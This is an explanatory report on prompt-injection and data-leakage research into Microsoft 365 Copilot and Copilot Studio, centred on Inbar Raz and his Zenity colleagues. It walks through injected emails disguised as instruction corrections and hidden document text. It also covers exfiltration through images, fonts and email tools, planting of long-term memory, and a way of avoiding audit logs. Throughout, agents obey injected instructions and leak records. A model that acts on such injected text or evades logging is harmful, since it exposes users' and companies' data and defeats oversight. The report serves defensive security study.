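# Inbar Raz on prompt injection and data leakage in Microsoft Copilot and Copilot Studio

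## Inbar Raz, his published work and the Microsoft products it concerns

Inbar Raz is an Israeli security researcher and Vice President of Research at Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents. Since 2024 he has given talks and written posts about how AI assistants leak company data. The talks focus on two Microsoft products. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant for office work that answers from the emails, chats and files its user is allowed to open. Copilot Studio lets employees build assistants on company data without writing code. Raz made his strongest claim about Copilot Studio in the abstract of *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, a 2024 talk at hack.lu, a security conference in Luxembourg. He argued that insecure defaults, plugins with too many permissions and wishful design make data leakage "probable, not just possible".

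Raz came to this work from reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. He started programming at nine, on a Dragon 64 home computer, and reverse engineering at fourteen, according to InfoconDB's *Inbar Raz*, an entry in a database of security conferences. The Org's *Inbar Raz*, a career profile, lists him as leading a section in an elite unit of Israeli military intelligence in 2006. From 2011 he built and ran the malware and vulnerability research group at Check Point, a large security company. He later studied automated attacks on websites at PerimeterX, then worked on the security of aircraft and cars at Argus, and then was head of research at Hunters. He joined Zenity in July 2023.

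### Talks and posts, 2024 to 2026

Raz has no known talk or post on AI assistants from 2023. His earliest known one is a session on 30 April 2024 at the Microsoft 365 Community Conference in Orlando, "The Error Up There: Security Needed for Copilots". Zenity advertised the session and its own booth in *Tradeshow* (2024). The abstract already contains most of the themes of his later work. It lists four concerns that companies were ignoring. The first is prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or builder's. The others are ways around data classification, uncertainty about what applications will do once they are running, and oversharing, which means giving people or bots access to more data than their work requires.

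In the same abstract, Raz challenged the idea behind the word "copilot", arguing that a copilot can do things a person neither expected nor asked for. In theory, its actions follow that person's intentions because it acts when the person asks it to.

The hack.lu talk followed on 24 October 2024. It had a 30-minute slot and has no known recording, but the abstract and a detailed outline survive. Most of the outline is about Copilot Studio. It covers the default settings, the data that bots can reach, and a tool named CopilotHunter, which scans for bots that anyone on the internet can use and then tries generated questions on them until they return sensitive data. Raz promised findings from "thousands of accessible bots". This is the number of bots the researchers targeted, and the abstract includes no figure for how many leaked data.

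Raz and Bargury (2025) presented *Living off Microsoft Copilot* at Disobey, a Finnish hacker conference. (Michael Bargury is Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer.) *Living off Microsoft Copilot* covers how an attacker already inside a company can exploit Microsoft 365 Copilot. They wrote that such an attacker can use Copilot to search for sensitive data, extract it without generating logs, and help write phishing messages to the victim's colleagues. They also promised a tool, LOLCopilot, that works with the default configuration in any tenant (an organisation's separate space in Microsoft's cloud) that has Microsoft 365 Copilot.

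Raz's written posts are on Zenity Labs, the company's research site, and cover a wider range of subjects. *AI Agents*, posted on 7 February 2025, does not name any Microsoft product. Raz argued that people trust language models too much because the models converse like people, and that agents then remove the last chance to check, since one machine acts on what another has decided. He added that many systems log an agent's actions as if the user had performed them, so the user gets the blame and investigators may never find the real cause. The post gives no example of this, but the hack.lu outline includes the same complaint about Copilot by name.

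Raz published *Autonomous Copilots* on Zenity Labs on 1 June 2025. It describes a sales tool that emailed him details of a deal he had nothing to do with. He does not name the tool's maker, and he mentions Copilot Studio once, as an example of bad default settings. According to the Zenity Labs archive, he published "LLM vs. LLM: It's a MAD world." on 10 June. Its title does not mention a Microsoft product.

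*0click Enterprise compromise* (2025), a talk on 9 August 2025 at WHY2025, a hacker camp in the Netherlands, again included Copilot among its targets. The others were OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Salesforce's Einstein. "0click" refers to a zero-click attack, which works without any action by the victim. The video collection *What Hackers Yearn 2025* (2025) includes a 51-minute recording of the talk.

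The rest of Raz's published work is mostly about other companies' products. *Clawdbot*, posted on Zenity Labs on 27 January 2026, covers a personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Raz also translated two sets of material into Spanish. One, from 2025, covers AgentFlayer, Zenity's name for a family of zero-click attacks whose targets include Copilot Studio. The other, which Zenity Labs' *Security Research* describes as the slides of a talk at ekoparty 2026, covers PleaseFix, a set of flaws in the Comet browser made by the AI company Perplexity.

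Of these ten items, three are mainly about Microsoft, all of them talks, and two cover Microsoft alongside other vendors. None of the four posts that Raz wrote in English is mainly about a Microsoft product. A full written argument by Raz about Copilot, with the evidence laid out, is hard to find.

### Whose research it is

Much of the evidence in those talks comes from colleagues. The Disobey talk shares its title with one Bargury gave in August 2024 at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. In Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* (2024), Bargury credited Tamir Ishay Sharbat with two of the Black Hat demonstrations, one where Copilot sends out sensitive data through web searches and another where it changes banking details, and Gal Malka with a third, where it lures users to a phishing site.

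It is less clear who gave the hack.lu talk. The programme page *Michael Bargury* on hack.lu lists Bargury and Raz as joint speakers, while the archived programme, in hack.lu's *Inbar Raz*, lists only Raz. The abstract also shares wording with that of a talk by Sharbat. Most likely, Zenity used a common text for its team's shared work, and whoever was travelling gave the talk.

The case is clearer for Raz's WHY2025 talk, whose abstract matches Black Hat's *AI Enterprise Compromise* (2025) almost word for word. In a press release dated 6 August, three days before Raz spoke in the Netherlands, Zenity (2025) named Bargury and Sharbat as the presenters of that research in Las Vegas. The "we" in the abstract's "we demonstrated" therefore refers to Zenity.

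The bylines on the research site show a similar pattern. Zenity Labs' *Authors* page lists six articles by Raz, 18 each by Sharbat and Avishai Efrat, and 16 by Bargury. Sharbat wrote the 2025 posts that dissect a Copilot Studio agent. Efrat reviewed Microsoft's repairs to its data controls and later mapped public Copilot Studio agents, and Dmitry Lozovoy studied how to make Microsoft 365 Copilot produce links. Raz's own contribution is mainly to argue what such findings mean for a company and to present them to audiences outside the big American conferences, though presenting a technical result does not make it his.

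Zenity also has a financial interest in this subject. According to its own timeline, it announced security for enterprise copilots in November 2023 and added Microsoft 365 Copilot in May 2024, the month after Raz's session in Orlando. In July 2024 it received a strategic investment from M12, Microsoft's investment arm, and in August it published its attacks on Copilot. By September 2025 Zenity (2025) was selling protection that runs inside Copilot Studio agents, in a partnership with Microsoft. So the company gains when customers worry about Copilot, and also has reasons to stay on good terms with Microsoft. A working demonstration is valid regardless of who paid for it, but Zenity's interest matters more for a word like "probable", which needs a supporting rate that the abstract doesn't give.

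### One question to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Suppose a sales manager asks Microsoft 365 Copilot which delivery date the company promised a customer. The language model wasn't trained on the company's mail, so Copilot starts with retrieval, which means it fetches documents or messages and adds them to the model's input. It searches the manager's mailbox, chats and shared files, and may also search the web. In this example, it finds two emails from the customer and a draft contract.

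The search runs with the manager's permissions, so it should not return a file that the manager may not open. In the hack.lu outline, Raz reported that Microsoft's case for Copilot's safety depends heavily on this restriction, then disputed that case. In most companies, though, people have permission to open much more than they need. If someone once put a salary list in a folder open to all staff, the manager can open it, and so can Copilot.

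Copilot then assembles one long text from Microsoft's standing instructions to the assistant (the system prompt), the manager's question, and passages from the emails and the contract. The model processes all of it and generates an answer, such as "14 March", with a link to the email that has the date.

Prompt injection exploits that assembly because the model receives the instructions, the question and the emails as text, with no firm boundary between the sentences it should obey and those it should only read. In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat. Willison gives an example in *Living off Microsoft Copilot*, a note on Bargury's material. Copilot's system prompt prohibited it from discussing its own instructions, but it disclosed them when asked to write them out with every letter shifted along the alphabet.

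In indirect prompt injection, an attacker without access to the chat places instructions in content that the assistant retrieves, such as an email or a shared file, and waits for somebody to ask about it. In our example, one of the customer's two emails could contain an instruction to give a different date, written in white on a white background. Both the email and the assistant's answer would look normal to the manager.

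In a February 2025 post on Zenity Labs, Raz illustrates this with a story about a friend who teaches social studies at a college. The friend told students to summarise an essay without ChatGPT, and added invisible text to the essay that gave a rude Aramaic word as one of the main points. Every paper handed in contained the word. The story is second-hand and gives no class size, and the students gave the essay to the model themselves, whereas Copilot would have fetched it. The mechanism is still the same. So is the second failure, which interested Raz more. The students could have read their summaries before handing them in, and apparently none did.

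Two older protections, sensitivity labels and data loss prevention (DLP), ought to help. A sensitivity label marks how confidential a document is and can trigger protections such as encryption. DLP rules detect sensitive data and stop it from leaving the organisation. If the draft contract is labelled "Confidential", a DLP rule can block the manager from emailing it to an outsider. But Copilot's answer is new text, and Raz asserted at hack.lu that the document's label does not carry over to it. If so, a rule that looks for the label will not detect the answer.

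### The same question to a Copilot Studio bot

The sales department might use Copilot Studio to build its own assistant for delivery dates. This report calls such a custom assistant a bot, though Microsoft now calls it an agent. The employee who builds it is its maker, often someone from the business side with no security training. The work is quick, and *A Copilot Studio Story* (Sharbat, 2025) describes the maker writing some instructions in plain English and pressing a few buttons. The bot can have its own tools and knowledge sources.

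Most of those tools come through connectors, ready-made links that let a bot read or change data in another system. According to the hack.lu outline, there are over 1,500 of them. Microsoft 365 Copilot had to piece the date together from old emails, but the delivery bot could use one connector to look up the order in the sales database and another to change the date.

Microsoft 365 Copilot and a bot built in Copilot Studio both retrieve data and use a model to answer a person's question, but the bot's maker decides several things that Microsoft fixed for its own assistant. One is who may ask. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers signed-in employees, while a bot may answer one team, the entire company or any visitor to a website. The maker also chooses the data, and the bot may reach it through the maker's own account, which lets people get answers from records they couldn't open themselves.

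An autonomous copilot starts work when an event occurs, such as an email arriving, without a person's request. The delivery bot, if set up this way, would read the customer's message as it arrived, look up the order and reply, possibly before anyone in the sales department had seen the message. Sharbat, in *AI Agents & 0-Click Exploits*, on Zenity Labs, placed the shift from assistants that look things up to agents that act in the background in a single year. A hidden instruction to Microsoft 365 Copilot has no effect until an employee asks a question that brings up the right email, but the autonomous bot acts on an instruction as soon as it is delivered, which makes the injection a zero-click attack.

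Makers can prevent much of this by restricting who can use the bot and what it can access, but those in a hurry will probably publish with Copilot Studio's default settings. According to Raz, in October 2024 those defaults made bots available on the public internet without requiring users to sign in.

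## How custom Copilot Studio bots become open to outsiders

According to Raz's outline for hack.lu, a bot by default was open to the internet without a login, was available to the whole organisation, let its maker set up a login without enforcing it, and let its users act under its maker's identity. At least the first of these defaults was out of date when Raz spoke in October 2024. In slides for Black Hat that August, Bargury gives a Microsoft Teams login as the default and adds that it "wasn't always the default".

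The text Zenity's team shared was probably written before the change. The claim that data leakage is probable already appears in the abstract for Bargury's Black Hat talk, *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* (2024), so it isn't Raz's alone. Raz and Bargury also gave the talk together at Ekoparty, a security conference in Argentina, as *15 Ways to Break Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2024), which has a 48-minute recording.

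### The four defaults

A bot's security settings now offer three choices, "No authentication", "Authenticate with Microsoft" and "Authenticate manually". Silberman explained in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerabilities*, on Zenity's site, that under the old default, a maker who never opened those settings published a bot without a login, and anyone with the link could chat with it. Microsoft is too reassuring when it states in its documentation that such a bot "can only access public information and resources", because its own table of knowledge sources classes uploaded documents as internal and lists no authentication requirement for them. Choosing "Authenticate with Microsoft" closes the bot to strangers. According to Microsoft, an administrator can also set a data policy that stops all makers from publishing bots without a login.

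Sharing a bot with the whole organisation doesn't by itself expose it to the internet, but it helps an outsider who has stolen an employee's password, because any employee's account can then reach the bot. In the sharing panel, the maker can pick named colleagues or everyone. Microsoft now shares new bots with no one by default and warns makers who select everyone. Administrators can cap the number of recipients. Bargury's slides cover the related mistake of making colleagues or outside guests co-owners of a bot they only need to use. Co-owners can download the files the maker uploaded.

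The unenforced login is easier to miss. A maker who wants a login outside Teams picks "Authenticate manually", fills in the details of a login service, and then has to turn on a separate switch, "Require users to sign in". If the switch is off, the bot asks users to sign in only when the conversation reaches a topic (a scripted branch) that needs it. The maker may well believe the bot is protected, while a stranger can use everything outside those topics. Turning on the switch fixes this, and with Microsoft's own login it is always on. With another company's login service, though, the maker can't choose which employees may chat, because the bot accepts anyone who can sign in.

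The fourth default is whose credentials a connector uses. When a maker adds a connector, Copilot Studio offers a choice between the user's credentials and the maker's. If the maker's are used, everyone who chats with the bot reads and changes records with the maker's permissions, and Silberman pointed out that the activity then looks like the maker's own. In notes on his talk, published by Zenity (2024), Bargury wrote that maker credentials were the default "for many months" and remained popular afterwards. On a bot without a login, this setting gives anonymous visitors the maker's access. Bargury described this combination in Dark Reading's *Creating Insecure AI Assistants With Microsoft Copilot Studio Is Easy* (2024) and called the early product "way overpermissioned".

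Selecting end-user credentials removes the problem, since an anonymous visitor has no credentials for the connector to use. Microsoft warns makers not to turn off the login on a bot with tools set up this way, because the tools would stop working.

### An uploaded file and an outsider's question

Suppose a maker in sales used the old defaults to build a bot that told colleagues what discounts they could offer. The maker uploaded a spreadsheet of current discounts, which also listed the customers who received them. Bargury's slides describe uploading as all-or-nothing, so the bot got the customer names as well as the discounts.

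Only the sales team could open the spreadsheet in its original folder. Copilot Studio indexed a copy for retrieval in Dataverse, Microsoft's database for such applications, where the folder's permissions did not protect it. Anyone with permission to use a bot can access the files uploaded to it, according to Microsoft's *Add unstructured data as a knowledge source*. If the bot doesn't require a login, that includes the public.

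The maker then published the bot. A customer's purchasing manager found its web address and asked what discount a competitor was getting. The bot searched the spreadsheet, added the matching row to the model's input and answered with the percentage. The purchasing manager didn't need prompt injection, because the bot was built to answer ordinary questions from the spreadsheet.

Linking to the file in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for shared documents, would have kept the purchasing manager out, because Copilot Studio checks a SharePoint user's own login before it answers and the manager had none. Requiring a login to use the bot would also have kept the manager out, but colleagues from other departments who could use the bot would still have had access to the whole spreadsheet.

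### The video and the shared transcripts

Most of this was public before Raz gave any of his known talks on AI assistants. Silberman's post explains Zenity's video *6 Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerabilities in 4 Minutes*, made by Bargury and his team. SecuritySenses' *Microsoft Copilot Studio Vulnerabilities* (2023) dates the post to December 2023, a week after the video. In one scene of the video, Bargury asks a bot about a layoff plan stored on a SharePoint site, and the bot gives it to him. Silberman calls this a prompt injection but describes it as "a simple request", which makes it closer to the purchasing manager's question.

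The video also covers a leak inside the company. To let makers check how their bots were doing, Copilot Studio kept transcripts of all bot conversations in one shared table that many people could read. An employee with no access to the human resources bot could look up what colleagues had asked it and what it had replied. Silberman accepted that Microsoft had a good reason to keep transcripts, but called the table "a clear violation of least privilege", the rule that people should have only the access their work requires. He wrote that this was the case "for now", so the product may have changed since.

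In a June 2025 post on Zenity Labs, Raz called the video as a whole "my favorite example" of default settings that work against the security of a customer's data. The video was about eighteen months old by then, and the post doesn't mention that Microsoft had since changed the login default.

### CopilotHunter and the 2024 figures

Bargury released CopilotHunter at Black Hat in August 2024 as a free addition to Zenity's attack tools. A company can use it to scan its own tenant, and anyone can use it to scan the whole internet. It needs no credentials, according to Zenity's *Assess your risk from AI apps, copilots, agents, and bots*. Bots have fairly predictable web addresses, so the tool tries likely ones. The reply from Microsoft's server shows whether a bot exists there and whether it requires a login. If a bot exists and requires no login, the tool can start asking it questions.

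It is uncertain how well the tool could question the bots in 2024. Dark Reading, like the hack.lu abstract, described it as using AI to get data out of them. But Bargury's August slides list only "basic bot interaction" among its working functions, with "advanced bot interaction" listed as a next step.

Raz promised findings from thousands of bots, including corporate credentials. Bargury's slides suggest how a bot could leak credentials without anyone uploading a password list: makers sometimes write a password directly into a connection or an automated task, the model reads it along with everything else, and it may turn up in an answer. The claim is therefore plausible, though the abstract gives no count of leaks.

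Bargury gave larger numbers to the press. He said that Zenity had scanned the internet and found "tens of thousands" of bots. That count includes bots that would not talk to him, since he told Dark Reading that the next step was to find out which ones would. PC Gamer's *Creating your own Microsoft Copilot chatbot is easy but making it safe* also reported that, according to Zenity, the average large US enterprise already had 3,000 bots, 63% of them discoverable online.

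These two figures can't come from the internet scan alone, because calculating the share of a company's bots that outsiders can discover requires internal data on how many bots it has. Zenity has such data for its customers. Its 2024 report on copilots and low-code apps drew on data from many of the world's largest organisations, according to CIO Influence's *Zenity Research Finds 62 Percent of Copilots and Low-Code Apps Contain Security*, and the 3,000 figure probably comes from similar data. Neither PC Gamer nor Dark Reading describes the sample. Zenity's product page, *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, gives an average of about 2,600 agents per enterprise.

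The figures also fit badly with Zenity's scan, which found tens of thousands of bots on the entire internet. If every company in the Fortune 500, the largest US firms by revenue, had the average of about 1,900 discoverable bots, together they would have more than 900,000. The scan may have missed most of them, since it could only find bots with predictable addresses, or the companies behind the average may have been unusually heavy users. Either way, 63% is a weak basis for estimating how many bots were exposed.

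Press reports also misread the word "discoverable". PC Gamer concluded that the average Fortune 500 company had about 2,000 bots "ready and willing" to hand over confidential information. The Daily Telegraph (2024) wrote that the public could operate 63% of private business chatbots. But a discoverable bot may still require users to sign in. One that doesn't may have no information beyond the company's opening hours, and some bots, such as the help bot on a shop's website, are meant to be public. A bot leaks data only if it is open to outsiders, has access to something confidential and gives it out when asked, and Zenity has not published a count of bots that meet all three conditions.

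### Microsoft's changes

Microsoft made login the default after Zenity reported the problem and before Bargury's talk. An older copy of Microsoft's documentation, from when the company still called bots copilots, also shows the Teams login on by default. Bargury still complained in his slides that the interface was "practically encouraging" makers to change the setting, because the Teams login limited where they could publish. But he told Dark Reading that Microsoft had fixed the issues he raised and given administrators new controls, including one that stops users from creating bots they can share publicly.

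In a statement that PC Gamer reprinted, Microsoft thanked Bargury and argued that his methods "require prior compromise of a system or social engineering". That is a reasonable reply to the attacks that start inside a company. It fits less well with another of his attacks that PC Gamer described, in which the malicious text arrives in a harmless-looking email, and it doesn't cover bots that anyone can open in a browser.

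PC Gamer noted that the new default did not apply to existing bots. Microsoft's current documentation still describes the older "classic chatbots" as needing no login by default. Administrators can now use a preview control to require a login for all bots in an environment (a separate workspace within the tenant), including older ones. A published bot that breaks the rule stops answering until somebody corrects it. The control only helps if an administrator turns it on, and some will hesitate to shut off bots that colleagues use every day.

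Copilot Studio also scans each bot and warns the maker before publication. The warnings cover three of Raz's four defaults: no login, sharing with everyone, and maker-provided credentials. Microsoft's list of warnings doesn't include one for a maker who sets up a login but leaves the sign-in switch off.

In February 2026, Microsoft published a list of ten common misconfigurations it had seen in customers' agents. The list includes sharing with the entire organisation, missing or optional logins, and use of the maker's credentials, so it covers all four of Raz's complaints in some form. It also includes passwords written into a bot, bots whose owners have left the company, and bots that can email an address chosen by the model, through which an indirect prompt injection can send data out. For each item, Microsoft supplies searches that a security team can run to find affected bots.

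Microsoft's main example is a help desk bot. A member of the support team connects it to an internal database and decides that it needs no login because it is meant only for colleagues. According to Microsoft, this bot has more than half of the ten problems, and security teams rarely get an alert when somebody creates one like it. The post gives no rates either. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since the searches run in Defender, its own security product. Still, the post is useful evidence because Microsoft runs Copilot Studio and confirms that the misconfigurations Raz listed occur in real organisations.

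The post is less clear about maker credentials. It says that tools use the end user's credentials by default, but also that makers end up using their own because that is the default for "certain tools". Months later, in July 2026, Microsoft (2026) still listed a control for blocking maker credentials as "in development". A notice reproduced on the site of the IT company itelio announced a preview, scheduled for 24 July, of a feature that prevents makers from sharing bots that depend on maker credentials.

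### What persists

Efrat's 2026 study, Zenity Labs' *Agentic Recon*, confirms that bots now require login by default, but Zenity still found open ones. It located tens of thousands of existing bots through their predictable addresses. The year before, it had found thousands that outsiders could explore, and this time the exposed bots had tools with more effect on the business. One bot gave out a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company. Efrat attributes such exposures to makers who add documents directly and require no login, as in the discount example.

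*Agentic Recon* is more careful than the 2024 press coverage. It states that finding a public agent is not necessarily evidence of a vulnerability, and it doesn't say what share of bots leaked data. It also reports that Zenity tried to warn the companies whose data it found, but often couldn't tell who was responsible for a bot, because makers are spread across departments and a bot's web address doesn't identify them.

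A login can't solve the problem for a bot meant for the public. Tenable, another security company, tested such a bot in *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025). The company built a travel agent in Copilot Studio that could create, look up and change bookings in a SharePoint file of invented customers and card numbers, and gave it instructions that restricted what it should do. The bot at first refused to list its tools, but it listed them all after the researchers reworded the request to look like instructions for the agent.

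Getting the card numbers was easier. Tenable had chosen a tool that fetches one booking at a time, expecting this to limit each customer to one record. When the researchers asked for three booking numbers in a row, the bot ran the tool three times and returned the card details for each. Nothing in the design connected a booking to the person asking about it. The researchers also got the bot to change the price of a trip from $1,000 to $0, which was possible because the permission to edit a booking included the price field.

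Tenable built the bot, chose its permissions and then attacked it, so the test doesn't show how many real bots have these flaws. A real bot could plausibly have them, though. Microsoft's safer default, end-user credentials, helps little here because customers have no account in the travel company's tenant. Someone at the company has to supply the bot's access to the bookings, and that access will cover every customer unless the maker builds a check outside the model that limits each visitor to their own booking.

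## How Copilot leaks data through borrowed permissions and retrieved content

A bot that runs on its maker's credentials gives everyone who uses it the maker's access. Microsoft 365 Copilot should avoid this problem, because it searches with the permissions of the person asking. Microsoft states in its privacy documentation that Copilot shows people only company data they already have permission to view. It repeated this in guidance updated on 18 August 2026, according to Collab365's *Microsoft details what Copilot can access and retain*.

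In the hack.lu outline, Raz replied that inheriting permissions in practice means impersonating the user. He complained that nobody can tell Copilot's activity from the user's, that Copilot uses stored credentials without the user's knowledge, that one user can get Copilot to act on behalf of another, and that answers lose the sensitivity label of the document they came from. His earlier Orlando abstract named another problem, oversharing. Some of these problems can leak data without an attacker.

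### Leaks without an attacker

Oversharing is the easiest problem to confirm, since Copilot's permission check lets any employee retrieve a salary list left open to all staff. Employees once had to know where the list was or stumble on it, but with Copilot, asking about a colleague's pay may be enough to find it.

Microsoft accepts in practice that inheriting a user's permissions is not enough, since it supplies tools that limit what Copilot can find. Restricted SharePoint Search confines Copilot and company-wide search to a list of approved sites. Microsoft describes it as a temporary measure while a company repairs its permissions, and leaves it off by default. Restricted Content Discovery hides individual sites from Copilot, although people with access can still open the files.

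Channel Agent, an assistant that answers questions inside a Teams channel, is an exception to the permission check. All channel members can see its replies, but it checks only the permissions of the person who asks, so it can summarise a file that some members aren't allowed to open. Microsoft documents this, warns the person asking, and lets administrators turn the agent off. Channel Agent's behaviour is the closest documented match to Raz's complaint that one user's access can end up serving another. Raz doesn't explain the method in his outline, but he more likely had in mind an attack through retrieved content.

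Raz's complaint about logs is mostly wrong as worded, at least for Microsoft 365 Copilot today. Microsoft has a separate type of audit record for Copilot activity, which shows who asked, when, which files Copilot accessed and what sensitivity labels they had. The record also has a field for whether Microsoft detected an injected instruction in a file.

But the records were unreliable for at least a year. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without the audit log recording the access. He could reproduce this by asking Copilot not to link to the file. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he explained that he found the problem by accident, so honest employees had probably triggered it too. Bargury had reported the same gap to Microsoft a year earlier. This supports Raz and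 Bargury's claim at Disobey that an attacker could extract data through Copilot without generating logs.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important", fixed it in August 2025 and told Korman it had no plans to inform customers. Tony Redmond, who writes for Microsoft 365 administrators, repeated the test in Office365ITPros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) and found the file details in the log.

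The audit records still have smaller gaps. They leave out the text of questions and answers, which investigators have to get through a separate tool, and they don't show when Copilot in Teams uses a meeting transcript. Raz's complaint is also more justified for bots that run on maker credentials, because their activity looks like the maker's.

There is less evidence on stored credentials. Raz's example was refresh tokens, which let software stay signed in without asking for a password again. He gave no case in the outline, and Microsoft doesn't mention the subject in its list of security considerations for Copilot. Maker credentials in Copilot Studio fit his description well enough.

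### What happens to the labels

Raz's heading for his complaint about labels, "Data classification becomes obsolete", was too strong. When Copilot answers in chat, it displays the highest-priority label among its sources. When it writes a new document from labelled files, the document inherits that label and its protections, and if Copilot can't apply the label, it doesn't add the text. At least some of this predates Raz's talk, because Bargury's Black Hat slides listed label inheritance among Microsoft's defences two months earlier. Bargury objected more narrowly that not everything has a label and that Teams messages never do.

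The narrower objections still hold. Messages in a Teams channel don't inherit their team's label, so Copilot can summarise a discussion from a team marked "Confidential" without showing any label. Microsoft describes similar gaps for SharePoint lists, the chat of labelled meetings, and data that plugins bring in from other systems. A DLP rule based on labels will miss such answers, though one based on the content itself, such as card numbers, might catch them.

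Companies can also use a stricter control, a DLP policy that blocks Copilot from using emails and documents with chosen labels. Redmond tested it with a confidential email about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot reported finding something but refused to disclose the contents.

For some weeks in early 2026, however, the policy failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers reported this on 21 January, and Microsoft blamed a code error in an advisory on 3 February. Redmond reported in Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) that a fix was reaching customers by 10 February. He pointed out that Sent Items is an obvious folder to test before release because confidential messages end up there. The harm was probably limited, since those folders mostly hold mail the user wrote, but Copilot could still use text that companies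 had set the policy to keep away from it.

### Indirect prompt injection in three parts

An outside attacker has no permissions for Copilot to inherit, so they must take over the Copilot of someone who has them. Bargury's slides divide the attack into a way in, control of the instructions, and a way out.

An attacker can plant a prompt injection in anything Copilot retrieves. An email is the simplest route, but Teams also accepts messages from people in other organisations, and Bargury found that Copilot read these without distinguishing them from internal ones. The injection works only if Copilot's search retrieves it, so the attacker writes it around a question the victim is likely to ask.

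The attacker takes control of the instructions by making it look as if the search result has ended and a correction from the user has begun. Bargury also showed that the injected text could determine which source Copilot cited. This matters because a careful user might notice a strange email in the list of references.

The way out is an action that sends data to the attacker or causes other damage. Microsoft had tried to block such actions by limiting Copilot's web access to Bing and keeping links and images out of answers. Bargury's team had to find ways around those limits.

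Bargury previewed two results for a reporter in TechTarget's *Zenity CTO on dangers of Microsoft Copilot prompt injections* (2024). In one, the attacker's email made Copilot replace one set of banking details with another. In the other, Copilot presented a fake Microsoft login page that would collect the victim's password. The victim didn't have to open the email, but did have to ask Copilot a question the attacker had anticipated. Bargury compared this to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on someone else's computer. The comparison is fair for the amount of control, though the banking example would send a payment to the wrong account rather than leak data.

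### Sharbat's replica of the McKinsey agent

An attacker who targets an autonomous agent doesn't have to wait for a user to ask it a question. In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about a customer service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Clients write to a single mailbox. The agent reads each message as it arrives, looks up the client's earlier projects, chooses a suitable consultant and emails them the request with the relevant background.

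Sharbat thought this design was unsafe and built a "slimmed-down replica" of it. Any email to the replica's mailbox started it. It had a file of about ten rows showing which representative handled which account, a tool for reading customer records in Salesforce, and a tool for sending email.

In *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, Sharbat (2025) attacked the agent with four emails, each disguised as a correction to its instructions. Each email contained a request to include certain information in the agent's outgoing message and send that message to the attacker. The agent answered the first with the names of its knowledge sources and the second with a list of its tools. Sharbat then used those names to request the data itself. The agent answered the third email with the whole account file and the fourth with dozens of Salesforce customer records, as many as fitted in one message. Nobody at the company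 had to click on anything or ask a question.

To do its job, the agent needed a mailbox open to strangers, access to customer records and the ability to send email. The attacker could therefore reach the agent through the mailbox and have it email customer records out.

Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March, rated it critical, issued a fix on 24 April and paid Zenity $8,000. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it had mainly added a filter that recognises prompt injections and stops them before they reach the agent. The original emails no longer worked, but Sharbat argued that an attacker could get past such a filter by rewording the instructions, hiding them in a harmless topic or switching language. He didn't show a reworded version succeeding.

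Redmond's outside view is useful because he thinks security researchers too often exaggerate to promote their companies, as he wrote in Office365ITPros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*. He took this case seriously because Microsoft's own security team had. He also agreed with Sharbat that the fix addressed the attack as described but left others possible, and he expected a "ping-pong contest" between attackers and Microsoft.

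Microsoft's confirmation is the strongest evidence, since it shows that the weakness was in Copilot Studio and not just in Sharbat's set-up. The replica is weaker evidence about McKinsey. Sharbat wrote that McKinsey let any email trigger its agent, but the only source he gives for the design is Microsoft's promotional video, which may well have left out restrictions on senders or recipients. He also wrote the replica's instructions himself. His first email already used the internal name of Copilot Studio's search tool, which he presents as something he learned from the second email, so he probably knew more at the start than a stranger would. The test shows that an agent built this way could leak customer records in early 2025, but not how many real agents were built this way or whether McKinsey lost any data.

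Within the year, in November 2025, Capsule Security reported a similar flaw it called ShareLeak, in which an attacker typed instructions into a SharePoint form that a Copilot Studio agent processed. According to Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, these instructions overrode the agent's own and sent data out through a connected email tool. The earlier attack also sent data out by email, but its instructions arrived in an email instead of a form. Microsoft patched ShareLeak on 15 January 2026, but Claw Times reported that the patch didn't fully prevent data from getting out.

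### Raz's claim at WHY2025

Raz gave his WHY2025 talk a month after Sharbat's account of the stolen records appeared. In the abstract, he promised complete attack chains, from first access to stolen data or other damage, against "most flagship enterprise AI assistants", including Copilot. Some chains needed one bad click and others needed none. An attacker could get data out by having the assistant display an image, and could keep a foothold with injected instructions that copied themselves through company documents.

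The abstract doesn't match these methods to products, so we can't tell from it which ones worked on Copilot or whether the Copilot chain needed a click. Sharbat's replica is better evidence for a zero-click attack on a Microsoft product. Raz's more important claim was that prompt injection in general is "not another bug we can fix" but a problem companies have to manage. If he was right, Microsoft's patches should have stopped particular attacks while new ones of the same kind kept appearing. Researchers outside Zenity have since provided a good test of this.

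### The flaws of 2026

Security researcher Johann Rehberger began reporting the flaws he calls Copirate 365 (CVE-2026-24299) to Microsoft in October 2025. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, he describes sharing a Word document that contained hidden instructions. When the victim opened it and typed a greeting to Copilot, Copilot searched the victim's mailbox for a particular email, then built a small web page and displayed a preview. The page requested a font from Rehberger's server, using an address that contained the text of the email.

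Microsoft had anticipated part of this, and Copilot removed ordinary image tags from such pages because attackers had been using images to carry data out since 2023. Rehberger first got around this with background images in a style sheet, then found that fonts worked in more places. The preview was also hidden by default, but he only had to add a request to show it.

He also planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory. When the victim asked for a summary of an Albert Einstein biography and replied to a follow-up question, Copilot silently saved the attacker's instruction. After that, it sent out any password the victim mentioned, even in new conversations. Microsoft reported the memory attack fixed in December 2025 and the font route fixed on 5 March 2026. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 5.3 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation.

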